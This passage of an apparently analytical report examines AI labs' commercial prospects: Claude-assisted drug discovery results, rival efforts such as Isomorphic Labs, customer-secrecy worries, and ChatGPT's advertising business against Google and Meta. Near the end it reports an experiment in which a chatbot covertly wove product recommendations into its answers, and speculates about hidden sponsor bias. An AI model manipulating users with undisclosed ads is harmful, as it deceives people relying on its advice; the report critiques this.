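| Divergence Labs | Designed about 35,000 antibodies | 23 promising candidates | A standard drug, for some candidates | Laboratory measurement |
| Generate Biomedicines | Redesigned part of a cancer therapy's genetic instructions | 70% shorter, about 10 times as many receptors | The standard version | Laboratory measurement |
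| Enveda | Checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents | Review time down 89% | Human reviewers | Time saved |
| The Column Group | Judged whether drug targets are worth pursuing | Tried on 45 pairs of target and disease | – | Trial of a software tool |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Assessed a trial plan and its odds of success | A first analysis from one prompt | An executive's estimate of several days | Opinion |

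BigHat wanted to improve two fragments of antibodies, which are proteins that attach to a particular target. One fragment seeks out cancer cells and the other keeps a drug in the body for longer. Claude had access to BigHat's experimental data and proposed altered versions, and BigHat's laboratory made and tested about 1,010 of them in ten weeks. Partway through, the usual measure of stability began to look misleading, so Claude and the scientists reanalysed the raw data and proposed a different one. In the end, the cancer-seeking fragment stayed dissolved at temperatures 18°C higher than before, and the other fragment clumped at less than a hundredth of the original rate.

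These properties help decide whether a molecule can become a medicine. But BigHat compared the new molecules with the old ones. Nobody measured the difference between what the scientists achieved with Claude and what they would have achieved in ten weeks without it, and a customer would be paying for that difference.

Divergence is working on food allergies, in which an antibody called IgE sits on immune cells and sets off the reaction. It wants a drug with one part that binds IgE and another that removes it from the cells. Claude turned this goal into a design plan and, working almost by itself, produced about 35,000 antibody designs in a month. Early tests found three that bind IgE and 20 that remove it, and three of the 20 seem to remove more than the standard drug does. That is about one promising candidate for every 1,500 designs, or a better rate if Divergence tested only some of them.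 Divergence still has to combine the two parts in one molecule.

Generate is trying to adapt CAR-T therapy, which works against some blood cancers, to treat solid tumours. In this therapy, doctors give a patient's immune cells a gene for a receptor that recognises cancer. Treating solid tumours requires room for extra genetic instructions, so six Generate scientists used Claude Code to shorten one stretch of the existing instructions by about 70%. Compared with cells carrying the standard version, cells with the shorter one made about ten times as many receptors, killed tumour cells more efficiently and stayed active for longer. Here too, there was no comparison with scientists working without Claude.

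The best evidence that Claude itself made the difference comes from Enveda. Its manufacturing chemists spent up to 75% of their time on paperwork, and a drug company cannot start a trial until its records meet strict quality standards. When Claude checked a set of documents, it found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven they had missed. The total review time, including a person's check of Claude's work, fell from 25.9 hours to 2.8, according to 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026). Claude also took four hours to draft a regulatory document that normally takes about three months. These results come from only one company, but other drug companies have a lot of similar paperwork.

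The Column Group, an investment firm, is using Claude to build a company called Pleiades that would run many drug programmes with a small staff. Its first tool assesses targets. If the tool works, it could be worth more than anything else in the table, because success in Phase 2 depends mostly on the choice of target. But 45 pairs are too few to show whether it works, which will become clear only when the targets it recommends succeed or fail in trials years from now.

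Bristol Myers Squibb joined most recently and plans to expand the work in 2027. Its evidence is a senior vice president's remark that one prompt produced a solid first analysis, which would otherwise take days.

Anthropic also gets private feedback on its models, a benefit not shown in the table. One of its aims was to learn where they do well and badly in drug development, and it says it has used the findings to decide what to improve first. Such feedback might make a lead last longer, although Anthropic has not published its list of priorities.

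### How much of the design work is Claude's?

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported that Claude had designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen molecule, for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%.

Claude did this by running specialist models rather than from its own knowledge of proteins. Protein designers already use these models every day, and anyone can download them, as Horsman (2026) notes in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*. The new finding was that a general model could coordinate them from written instructions. Anthropic published those instructions, about 30,000 tokens of advice on which tools to use, how they fail and which scores to trust, so a competitor can give the same text to its own model.

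The work took about 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly $50,000 of compute at the price of about $4 an hour implied by Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). Horsman guesses that laboratory tests cost at least another $100,000, so testing probably cost twice as much as computing, even in a task chosen to show off AI.

Since then, Claude has sped up more than 30 of the open specialist models about fourfold on average, in under four weeks. Anthropic gave away the code, which makes the models cheaper for everyone to run. This makes sense for a company that sells the coordinating model, because cheaper tools mean more projects that need coordinating, but customers can still use GPT or Kimi instead.

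People outside biology can now attempt this work too. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes a project with Citrini Research, an investment research firm, in which Claude worked from one prompt and four follow-ups. Two laboratory companies then tested 211 of its designs. Having candidate proteins is no longer much of an advantage when a financial analyst can commission them. pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect* argues more broadly that the tools of AI drug discovery are becoming a commodity.

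A binder is also far from being a drug. In SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big*, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, who runs the AI drug company Xaira, explains that a molecule must also be stable and easy to manufacture. He expects fast progress on those properties but doesn't think anyone will soon be able to generate a finished candidate automatically. BigHat's results are useful because they concern these properties.

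### Mithril's muscle drugs

Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine in July 2026 and announced the purchase in October, without giving a price. Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, was its only full-time employee. He had part-time scientific advisers and money from the venture firm Atlas Venture, and he paid 11 outside laboratories to do the experiments. Claude organised contracts, tracked projects, planned experiments, sorted data and drafted emails.

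The more advanced of Mithril's two programmes targets LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy, a children's disease that no current treatment can slow. Patients lack laminin α2, a protein that helps hold muscle fibres to the tissue around them. Their muscles make more of a similar protein, laminin α4, but it does not attach properly to the muscle cell. Mithril designed an antibody to link the two, with one arm that binds laminin α4 and another that binds a molecule on the cell's surface.

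In mice without laminin α2, the highest dose roughly doubled grip and muscle strength compared with mice given a liquid without the drug. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the study, and one died in the high-dose group. If that group also had eight mice, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the drug's favour about one time in seven, so the strength result is better evidence for the drug than the deaths are.

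This is the only drug result in Anthropic's October announcement that involves live animals and an untreated comparison group. Mithril went from the idea to this mouse experiment in less than 18 months. Anthropic says a human trial could start in late 2028 at the earliest, if the drug keeps working. If the remaining steps take the average time, approval would come around 2036, although regulators sometimes move faster on rare diseases.

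Mithril also shows that one experienced person can run a drug programme using Claude for the administration. This is stronger evidence for Claude's value as a product than for Anthropic's prospects as a drug company, because any biotechnology founder can buy the same help.

Anthropic's other purchase, Coefficient Bio, brought in expertise rather than drugs near the clinic. The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup* puts its staff at fewer than ten, so the reported price was more than $40 million per employee.

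### Selling models to drug companies

Anthropic's agreement with Novo Nordisk, announced on 16 September, is closer to Anthropic's normal business. Jensen reports that the first project tests Claude Science on a few research and development tasks where the companies expect the largest gains, and that Novo will also use Anthropic's models to write software. Novo disclosed no financial terms, so there is no sign of milestones or royalties. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* also lists Sanofi and AbbVie as Anthropic customers.

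In August, Anthropic previewed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory machines. Genentech, an American biotechnology company owned by Roche, used it to connect a pipetting robot, a robotic arm and a measuring instrument and run an automated test of protein concentration. The experiment was simple, but it is a step towards automating laboratory work, which is now the bottleneck in research.

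In a survey of 80 drug industry leaders and insiders by the investment bank TD Cowen, cited in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026), respondents estimated that AI had cut the cost and time of preclinical work by up to 70%. Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, thinks new models could cut development from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could double the success rate from 8% to 16%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. Nobody has shown either improvement yet. Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said in Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (2025) that it was too early to tell whether AI was delivering better drugs.

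OpenAI has a dedicated line of models for drug discovery, called Rosalind. On 30 October 2026 it opened the newest, GPT-6 Rosalind, to outside developers who pass a vetting process. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model is priced at three times the previous version.

A tripled price is unusual in a market where prices for a given ability halve every few months. It suggests that OpenAI believes specialists will pay for something general models do not offer. Vetting customers may also support the price. Labs restrict what their general models will do in biology because the same knowledge can help someone make a weapon, so approved customers are partly paying for access to restricted abilities. But the makers of open-weight models may not impose the same restrictions, and a list price doesn't show how much OpenAI sells.

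OpenAI has also worked with Moderna on personalised cancer vaccines, according to The Next Web. Its most concrete published result is still its work with Ginkgo, which made laboratory protein production cheaper but did not produce a drug. OpenAI has announced no drug programme of its own comparable to Mithril's, so its case for a share of sales depends on what its models might do for others.

### Isomorphic Labs

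Isomorphic has the most money and the longest record. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $5 billion funding round on 17 November, led by the investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, with more money from Alphabet. It had raised $2.1 billion in May and $600 million in March 2025, so the three rounds total $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The two 2026 rounds were the largest in biotechnology that year, according to Jensen's *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (2026).

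Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that each approved drug costs $516 million, including the cost of failures. Isomorphic's $7.7 billion would pay for about 15 approved drugs at that cost, but fewer than two at the highest published estimate. Either way, Isomorphic can afford to take some drugs through trials itself, which few AI companies can do.

Isomorphic Labs' technology started with AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In February 2026, the company presented a successor, IsoDDE, which was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins. IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a molecule binds, which helps chemists decide which molecules to make.

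Isomorphic has its own programmes in cancer and immune diseases, also works on drugs for partners, and reports positive preclinical results. But it is behind schedule. Its founder, Demis Hassabis, first hoped to start human trials in 2025, then by the end of 2026. The Next Web wrote in spring 2026 that the company's drugs were entering trials, but in November Hassabis was still talking about driving the first ones "towards clinical trials". To meet the end-of-2026 target, Isomorphic would have had to start dosing people within six weeks of that announcement.

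A delay of a year or so is normal in this industry and is little evidence of whether the drugs work, but it does matter for the claim that AI makes everything faster. Isomorphic was founded in 2021, so it will have taken at least five years to start Phase 1. An ordinary drug takes five to six and a half years on average, counting both discovery and the nonclinical stage. Isomorphic spent part of its five years building the technology, so its next drugs may take less time.

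### Drug companies' own AI

Drug companies are investing in AI drug discovery themselves as well as buying from the labs, and Eli Lilly has gone furthest. In January 2026, Lilly and Nvidia agreed to spend up to $1 billion over five years on a joint laboratory for AI drug discovery. Lilly also pays Isomorphic to design molecules for some targets, and BioSpace reports that Lilly has extended its work with Insilico Medicine in a deal worth up to $2.75 billion.

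Lilly also shares its own models through TuneLab, a programme it started in September 2025. TuneLab gives small biotechnology companies free access to models trained on experiments that Lilly says cost more than $1 billion to run. In return, the companies help improve the models with their own data through federated learning, in which each company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model. Lilly combines the changes without seeing any company's molecules.

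Lilly gets better models from the data of companies it may later want to buy or license from, and no AI lab receives that data. The data in TuneLab includes unpublished failures.

Lilly already buys from several AI suppliers, as Huxiu expects large drug companies to do. It can use a general model for documents, a specialist's system for molecules and its own model for predicting toxicity. A lab selling general models competes with every other lab for the document work, and with firms that have better data for the work on molecules and toxicity.

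### AI-designed drugs in patients

Insilico's rentosertib probably has the best clinical result so far of any drug whose target and molecule both came from AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs until patients cannot breathe. Insilico's software identified the protein TNIK as the target, then designed a molecule to block it.

Xu, Ren and colleagues published a Phase 2a trial of rentosertib in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave 71 patients in China a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks and measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. Forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

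This is a better kind of evidence than anything the labs have, because it comes from patients who were randomly assigned to treatments. It also bears on the harder problem of choosing targets. But the groups were tiny. The plausible range for the high dose ran from a gain of 11 millilitres to a gain of 186, and for the placebo from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76, so the ranges overlap. The trial mainly tested safety, and a larger one has to confirm the benefit.

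Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has got further. The biotechnology company Nimbus designed it with software from Schrödinger. The software relies mainly on simulating the physics of molecules, so it is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Its target was also already well known. Takeda bought the drug in 2023, after Phase 2, for $4 billion upfront. In December 2025, Takeda reported success in two Phase 3 trials.

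As a shareholder in Nimbus, Schrödinger received about $147 million from that sale, less than 4% of the upfront price. Most of the rest went to the other investors, who had paid to develop the drug. A software supplier can evidently do well from a successful drug, but in this case it had to take a stake at the beginning, before anyone knew whether the work would produce a drug.

### Can a lab keep its customers' secrets?

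On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

The discovery soon led to a dispute, which CNN covered in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). A team at the University of Copenhagen had been working on the same thing and shared its unpublished results with Claude. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research there, called Anthropic's discovery "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of copying deliberately, and thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than the company suggested.

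Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, the two most worrying routes for a leak were closed. It is also quite plausible that the two groups made the discovery independently, since both were looking for unusual patterns in DNA and many researchers have access to DNA databases. The reply does not settle how much people guided the agents, but that affects who deserves credit, not whether customers' secrets leaked.

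Customers cannot check any of this from outside, which is a problem for Anthropic. Drug companies have more at stake than academics because a patent goes to whoever files first. Anthropic now also has its own drug programmes, which give it a motive that a pure software supplier would not have. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* warns that drugmakers may come to see Anthropic as a competitor.

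Safety rules add another complication. Since September, Anthropic has relaxed its biology restrictions for life-science organisations that pass a review. 日本時事新聞 says monitoring has moved from refusing requests on the spot to checking them afterwards, which presumably requires keeping records of those customers' requests. A drug company worried about secrecy would want strict limits on who can see the records.

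Customers can protect themselves by keeping their most valuable data out of outside models or by running an open-weight model on their own machines. Either option reduces what a lab can earn from the work where its model might be most valuable.

### Software or drugs?

The results so far support the labs selling software much more than owning drugs. Enveda's is the clearest example, but it also shows that a lab may keep little of the benefit. If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, Claude saved about $2,300 on those 1,061 pages. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so at about 1,000 tokens a page, Enveda could have it read all of them 20 times for less than $100. Enveda would keep more than 95% of the saving, and if Anthropic tried to charge much more, Enveda could switch to GPT.

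Volume may make up for that. If Bristol Myers Squibb pays $100 a month for each of 30,000 employees, Anthropic receives $36 million a year in revenue. At a 40% gross margin, its gross profit is about $14 million a year, slightly more than the entire present value of a 5% royalty on a typical new drug candidate.

To support a strategy of owning drugs, Anthropic has one encouraging study in mice, and Isomorphic has a great deal of money and results that are early or unpublished. The strongest evidence comes from rentosertib and zasocitinib, which suggest that computer-designed drugs can work in patients and earn their owners billions. But neither came from a frontier lab, and a better general model would not have made their trials cheaper.

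Anthropic's plan to concentrate on neglected diseases avoids most of the conflict with customers such as Novo Nordisk, which has little reason to mind a competitor in a rare muscular dystrophy. But CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* presents medicine as part of how the company will justify its share price after its stock-market listing. Anthropic would have to move into common diseases, where its best customers already sell drugs, for medicine to make a noticeable difference to a company valued at $2 trillion.

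## Can ChatGPT build an advertising business to rival Google's and Meta's?

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the start of December, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $2 billion to $3 billion a year, depending on how much of the holiday rush you count. That is very fast growth for a new advertising business, but the revenue is only about 1% of what Google earns from ads.

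Advertising brings in money within weeks, sooner than drug royalties, and the price of a customer's attention doesn't fall with the price of tokens. But Google and Meta have spent about two decades building what advertisers pay for.

### How an advertising platform earns money

A platform's ad revenue is the number of users times the number of ads each user sees times the average price of an ad. The price depends mostly on how likely the ad is to lead to a sale. Google's search engine does well because someone who types "plumber near me" clearly wants to hire one. Advertisers call this intent. Most people open Facebook or Instagram without planning to buy anything, so Meta relies on targeting, using what people have looked at, clicked on and bought to predict which ads will interest them.

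Google and Meta sell most of their ad space through automatic auctions, and OpenAI does the same. It describes its auction as second-price and weighted by relevance. Suppose a meal-kit company bids up to $4 a click and the platform expects 1% of viewers to click its ad, so each showing is worth 4 cents. A supermarket bids $5, but only 0.6% of viewers are likely to click, so each showing of its ad is worth 3 cents. The meal-kit company wins and pays $3 a click, just enough to match the supermarket.

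If a restaurant chain joins the auction with an ad worth 3.5 cents, the meal-kit company still wins but now pays $3.50. The platform earns more even though nobody raised a bid. A platform therefore needs many advertisers competing for the same users.

Advertisers also want proof that the ads cause sales. Suppose a shop randomly chooses 100,000 people to see an ad and another 100,000 not to see it. If 500 people in the first group buy and 400 in the second do, the ad caused about 100 of the 500 sales. Google and Meta can run such tests, and their systems have learned from years of purchase records who is likely to buy. In Teece's terms, those records and the advertisers who supply them are complementary assets.

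### How ads in ChatGPT work

OpenAI shows ads to adults on its Free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. Its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* rules out ads on all the more expensive plans, in accounts that seem to belong to under-18s, and near conversations about health or politics. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose features such as image generation.

These rules exclude some of the people advertisers would most like to reach, since people who pay $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus evidently spend money online. But a Plus subscriber brings in $240 a year, about as much as 100 users who see ads, so OpenAI has good reason not to annoy subscribers with ads.

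ChatGPT shows a labelled ad below its answer. OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot influence the answers. The ad system chooses an ad by comparing the conversation with the ad's text, the page it links to and "context hints", which are advertisers' descriptions of conversations where their product would be relevant. If the user allows personalised ads, the system can also use past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to ads. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* explains that users who decline personalisation get ads based on the current topic and limited information such as their general location and device type.

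OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as views, clicks, spending and conversions, which are purchases or other actions that follow an ad. Advertisers don't see anyone's chats, name or precise location, but they can send OpenAI data about what their customers buy. The trade news site PPC Land notes that OpenAI's privacy policy allows this without specifying which kinds of purchase data it covers. OpenAI needs such data to learn which conversations lead to sales. Google and Meta can already learn what leads to sales from their own records.

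OpenAI first sold ads only by the view, on terms that suited large companies. Early advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 and received weekly spreadsheets of clicks and views, according to PPC Land. The Keyword reported that some partners were paying $25 to $35 per thousand views, and that OpenAI had cut the minimum to $50,000. In May 2026, OpenAI opened a self-service tool, removed the minimum and began selling ads by the click (Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026)).

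OpenAI now recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. An ad priced at $30 per thousand views costs the advertiser 3 cents a view, and paying $3 to $5 a click would cost the same if 0.6% to 1% of views led to a click. If OpenAI set its recommendation to match the earlier prices, it expected roughly that click rate.

### From launch to a $3 billion run rate

ChatGPT's ads passed a run rate of $100 million within six weeks and $1 billion by 31 August, less than 200 days after launch (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026)). Google took about three years from the launch of AdWords in 2000 to reach $1 billion in annual revenue. The technology writer John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's rise, doubts that OpenAI is repeating that rise (*Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026)). One difference is that Google had to build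 its audience while it learned to sell ads, whereas ChatGPT already had around 900 million weekly users.

By October, OpenAI had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Revenue grew more slowly, from $1 billion a year in August to $2 billion before the holidays, so the average per advertiser fell from $50,000 to about $20,000. Most of the new advertisers must be small or only experimenting, but they still make the auctions more competitive.

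The latest figures are from early December, when Friar said ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue had risen from $2 billion before the holiday period to $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). The $3 billion figure probably overstates what OpenAI will earn from ads in a year, because it reflects the busiest days of the year for advertisers.

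A run rate of $2 billion is about $38 million a week, and $3 billion is about $58 million. If the run rate is based on a single week, about $20 million of extra revenue that week would raise it by $1 billion. If OpenAI earned $58 million in the holiday week and $38 million in each of the other 51, its revenue for the year would be about $2 billion. Friar did not say which period she used. In August, the run rate was one month's revenue times twelve, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026). Using a full month would smooth out some of the holiday peak.

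OpenAI is well short of its target for 2026. It told investors to expect $2.5 billion of ad revenue this year and $100 billion by 2030 (Axios (2026)). Digiday estimated that OpenAI had booked about $330 million by the end of August. If monthly revenue then rose steadily from $83 million to $167 million by the end of November, those three months added about $375 million. Even if revenue stayed at the Cyber Monday pace throughout December, that month would add $250 million, for a total of just under $1 billion.

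Ads are still one of the few parts of OpenAI that are clearly growing. OpenAI's total revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)), so ads made up 4% to 6% of the total. In spring, the ad pilot's $100 million run rate was about 0.4% of OpenAI's annualised second-quarter revenue.

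Forecasts for 2030 differ widely. The research firm eMarketer expects OpenAI to have about $5.4 billion of ad revenue that year, one-eighteenth of OpenAI's target, according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate*. WPP Media, part of a large advertising group, expects worldwide revenue from generative AI ads to reach $100 billion by then. OpenAI would have to win that entire market, including Google's share, to meet its target. eMarketer's forecast looks too low now that OpenAI's ad revenue is running at $2 billion a year, but OpenAI's target requires that revenue to more than triple every year.

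### What each user is worth

OpenAI said in August that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users, so a $3 billion run rate is at most about $3 per user a year. The figure falls to $2.50 with the 1.2 billion reported for the end of September.

Google's ad revenue was $81.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (PPC Land (2026)). Third-quarter ad revenue was 10.6% higher than a year earlier (Engage's *Alphabet, ricavi a +25% nel terzo trimestre* (2026)), or about $82 billion. Google does not publish a count of its users, so the table assumes 4 billion. In its 2025 accounts, Meta reported ad revenue of about $196 billion and 3.58 billion people using at least one of its apps each day.

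| Business | Ad revenue, per year | Users | Ad revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, before the holidays | $2bn | 1.2bn a week | $1.70 |
| ChatGPT, after Cyber Monday | $3bn | 1.2bn a week | $2.50 |
| Meta, 2025 | $196bn | 3.58bn a day | $55 |
| Google, third quarter of 2026 times four | $328bn | 4bn (assumed) | $82 |

These definitions explain only part of the gap. Someone who opens ChatGPT once a week counts as a user, while Meta counts only the people who use its products on a given day. If half of ChatGPT's weekly users come every day, its ads earn $5 per daily user, still less than a tenth of Meta's figure. Even if Google had 5 billion users instead of 4 billion, it would still earn $66 from each.

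Revenue per user also varies widely by country. In the last quarter of 2023, when Meta last published the split for Facebook, it earned about $68 from each user in the United States and Canada and about $5.50 from each user in Asia and the Pacific. OpenAI began selling ads in the United States, the most valuable market, so each new country will probably add less revenue per user.

ChatGPT has little room for ads. At $30 per thousand views, earning $2.50 per user a year takes 83 ads, or fewer than two a week. To earn Meta's $55 at that price, ChatGPT would have to show every user five ads a day. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports about 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or fewer than four per user a day. Even an ad under every answer would not bring in $55 per user unless people used ChatGPT more or advertisers paid more per view.

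Advertisers will pay more to reach users who are about to buy something, but most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with shopping. Chatterji and colleagues classified only about 2% of messages as questions about products to buy. Many other conversations, such as planning a kitchen renovation, could still interest an advertiser. OpenAI's case for its ads is that people explain their goals and constraints in detail, which should give the system more information than a few search words would.

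Ads also have to cover the cost of computing each answer. For a user who sends four messages a day, $2.50 a year in ad revenue is about 0.2 cents a message. The low-cost OpenAI model that Roodman and Bye described answers a hard science question for about 0.04 cents at list prices, so ads could already cover simple answers, although long research tasks and images cost far more. In advertising, falling token prices help OpenAI because its costs fall with them, while its revenue depends on what a customer is worth to the advertiser.

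### Do the ads work?

Advertisers have had mixed results so far. In late August, days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion run rate, agencies complained on LinkedIn that they saw no results from the ads (MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*). These complaints are weak evidence, because dissatisfied agencies have more reason to post and their campaigns may have been small or badly designed. OpenAI's own evidence is no stronger. Its August announcement cites an online shop that made $3 of sales for every $1 it spent on ads over 28 days, but OpenAI chose that example.

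A threefold return may not be profitable. If a shop keeps 30% of each sale after paying for the goods, $3 of sales from $1 of ads leaves it with only 90 cents. Some of the buyers would also have bought without the ad, so the true return is lower. However, OpenAI also cites a technology partner's finding that more than 80% of the visitors from its ChatGPT ads were new customers, who are less likely to have bought anyway and may come back.

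People in the advertising industry gave AdExchanger mixed reviews of ChatGPT's ad platform. Rajeev Nair, co-founder of the measurement company Lifesight, called it "very rudimentary", with limited ways to track purchases or choose an audience. An executive at the agency Butler/Till complained that agencies could not manage several clients in one place, and that OpenAI hardly explained how to write a context hint. But an executive at the agency Mile Marker said the ads were bringing in additional sales, and one at M+C Saatchi Performance said ChatGPT's users often showed stronger intent than people who see ordinary display ads.

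Many ads also appear beside conversations that are only loosely related to a purchase. AdExchanger gives the example of someone who asks how to structure a résumé and sees an ad for Canva, a design program. That person might sign up months later without clicking on the ad. Lifesight found that ChatGPT conversations without ads lead people to visit a brand's website weeks or months later. If ads have a similar effect, click counts will understate their value, but Nair says his company needs about six months of data to measure the effect. Until then, he expects clients to pay for ChatGPT ads out of their "test" budgets.

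Those budgets are small, which could explain how OpenAI gained so many advertisers while the average one spent less. Many advertisers also received free credits. OpenAI told AdExchanger that the $1 billion run rate excludes these credits, but some advertisers may leave once they have to pay for every ad.

### How Google and Meta have responded

Google is also an AI lab, but here it matters mainly as the incumbent whose search ads ChatGPT threatens. It now answers many searches with summaries at the top of the results page, called AI Overviews, and offers a chat-like version of search called AI Mode. Users satisfied with these answers could have no reason to click on an ad. In late 2025, Google told investors that AI Overviews earned about as much from ads as ordinary search did, and that it was still in the early stages of testing ads in AI Mode (StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*).

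Google's search revenue grew strongly in the first half of 2026, but growth has slowed since. In the second quarter, revenue was 17% higher than a year earlier, which Pichai linked to people using AI Overviews and AI Mode (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). In the third quarter it was 12% higher, at $63.35 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). That was almost the same as in the second quarter, whereas in 2025 it rose by more than 4% between the same two quarters.

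ChatGPT's ads can explain only a small part of the slowdown. If search had kept growing at 17%, Google would have earned about $2.8 billion more in the third quarter. OpenAI's ad revenue that quarter was roughly $250 million, less than a tenth of the shortfall, and some of that money would not have gone to Google anyway.

People were not abandoning Google's search engine either. Pichai said that searches were growing faster than at any time in the past five years. But paid clicks rose only 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months, and the price per click rose 4% (Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). If searches are growing faster while paid clicks are growing more slowly, the extra searches must be producing fewer ad clicks. Google's own AI answers may be part of the reason. But one quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and paid clicks were growing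 by only 7% a year earlier.

Google's chat assistant, Gemini, had reached 1 billion users by October 2026. In January 2026, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said the company had no plans to put ads in it. Google can wait because its search revenue covers its costs. Users of a free assistant with ads give up attention instead of money, so if Gemini is just as good and has no ads, OpenAI cannot show many ads without losing users, just as a lab cannot charge much more than an equally good rival.

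Meta can profit from chatbot conversations without putting ads in them, whereas OpenAI has to earn its money within the chat. Since December 2025, Meta has used what people say to its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. It excludes sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, and it did not introduce the practice in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. If someone chats about hiking, Meta can show them ads for boots on Instagram, where it already has ad space, millions of advertisers and the tools to measure sales.

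ChatGPT does not seem to have hurt Meta's ad business so far. Meta's total revenue grew 22% in 2025, although that was before ChatGPT carried ads. Meta also has less to fear than Google, because few people use ChatGPT for what they do on Meta's apps, such as looking at friends' photos. The more direct threat to both companies is that people might spend less time on their services, or let an agent shop for them without looking at ads.

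Google and Meta are also using AI to produce ads and run campaigns, which lets them earn more from their existing users. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's ad revenue was about $8 billion higher than a year earlier. OpenAI would need almost three years at its Cyber Monday pace to earn that additional $8 billion.

### Will users still trust the answers?

People ask ChatGPT for advice, so running ads gives it a conflict of interest. In May 2024, Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as "a last resort" for OpenAI, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). The agency says OpenAI changed its position because subscriptions alone could not cover its losses.

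In March 2026, OpenAI reported that ads in ChatGPT had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them (OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026)). In August it said the measures remained strong. It gave no figures and did not explain how it measures trust. The March result also came from a pilot in which users saw few ads, so it is weak evidence of how users would react to the number of ads OpenAI would need to reach $100 billion.

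*GenAI Advertising*, a 2024 experiment by Tang and colleagues, is less reassuring about ads inside a chatbot's answers. Each of the 179 participants used a chatbot that had no ads, worked product recommendations into its answers without saying so, or did the same but labelled them. Most participants had trouble noticing the unlabelled ads and rated those answers more highly. When participants learned about the ads, they found them manipulative, intrusive and less trustworthy.

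The experiment doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT, which puts ads below the answer and is supposed to give the same answer it would without them. Users are therefore likely to object less. But the result shows why OpenAI might be tempted to change its rules later. Ads hidden in the answers would probably sell more products without annoying users, at least until they found out, and outsiders would struggle to detect a slight bias towards sponsors.

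Anthropic ran commercials during the Super Bowl in February 2026 with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." They showed assistants slipping sales pitches into their advice, which OpenAI has promised not to do. Altman called the campaign "dishonest", according to WrittenlyHub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort*.

Anthropic also made a better argument in a written statement. It said that someone who mentions sleeping badly should get help finding the cause, but a company that sells ads has a reason to see a chance to make a sale. Anthropic objects even to separate, labelled ads because they reward a company for keeping people in the chat. OpenAI replies that it doesn't optimise for time spent, but its ad revenue depends on how many ads people see, so it has a financial incentive to break that promise.

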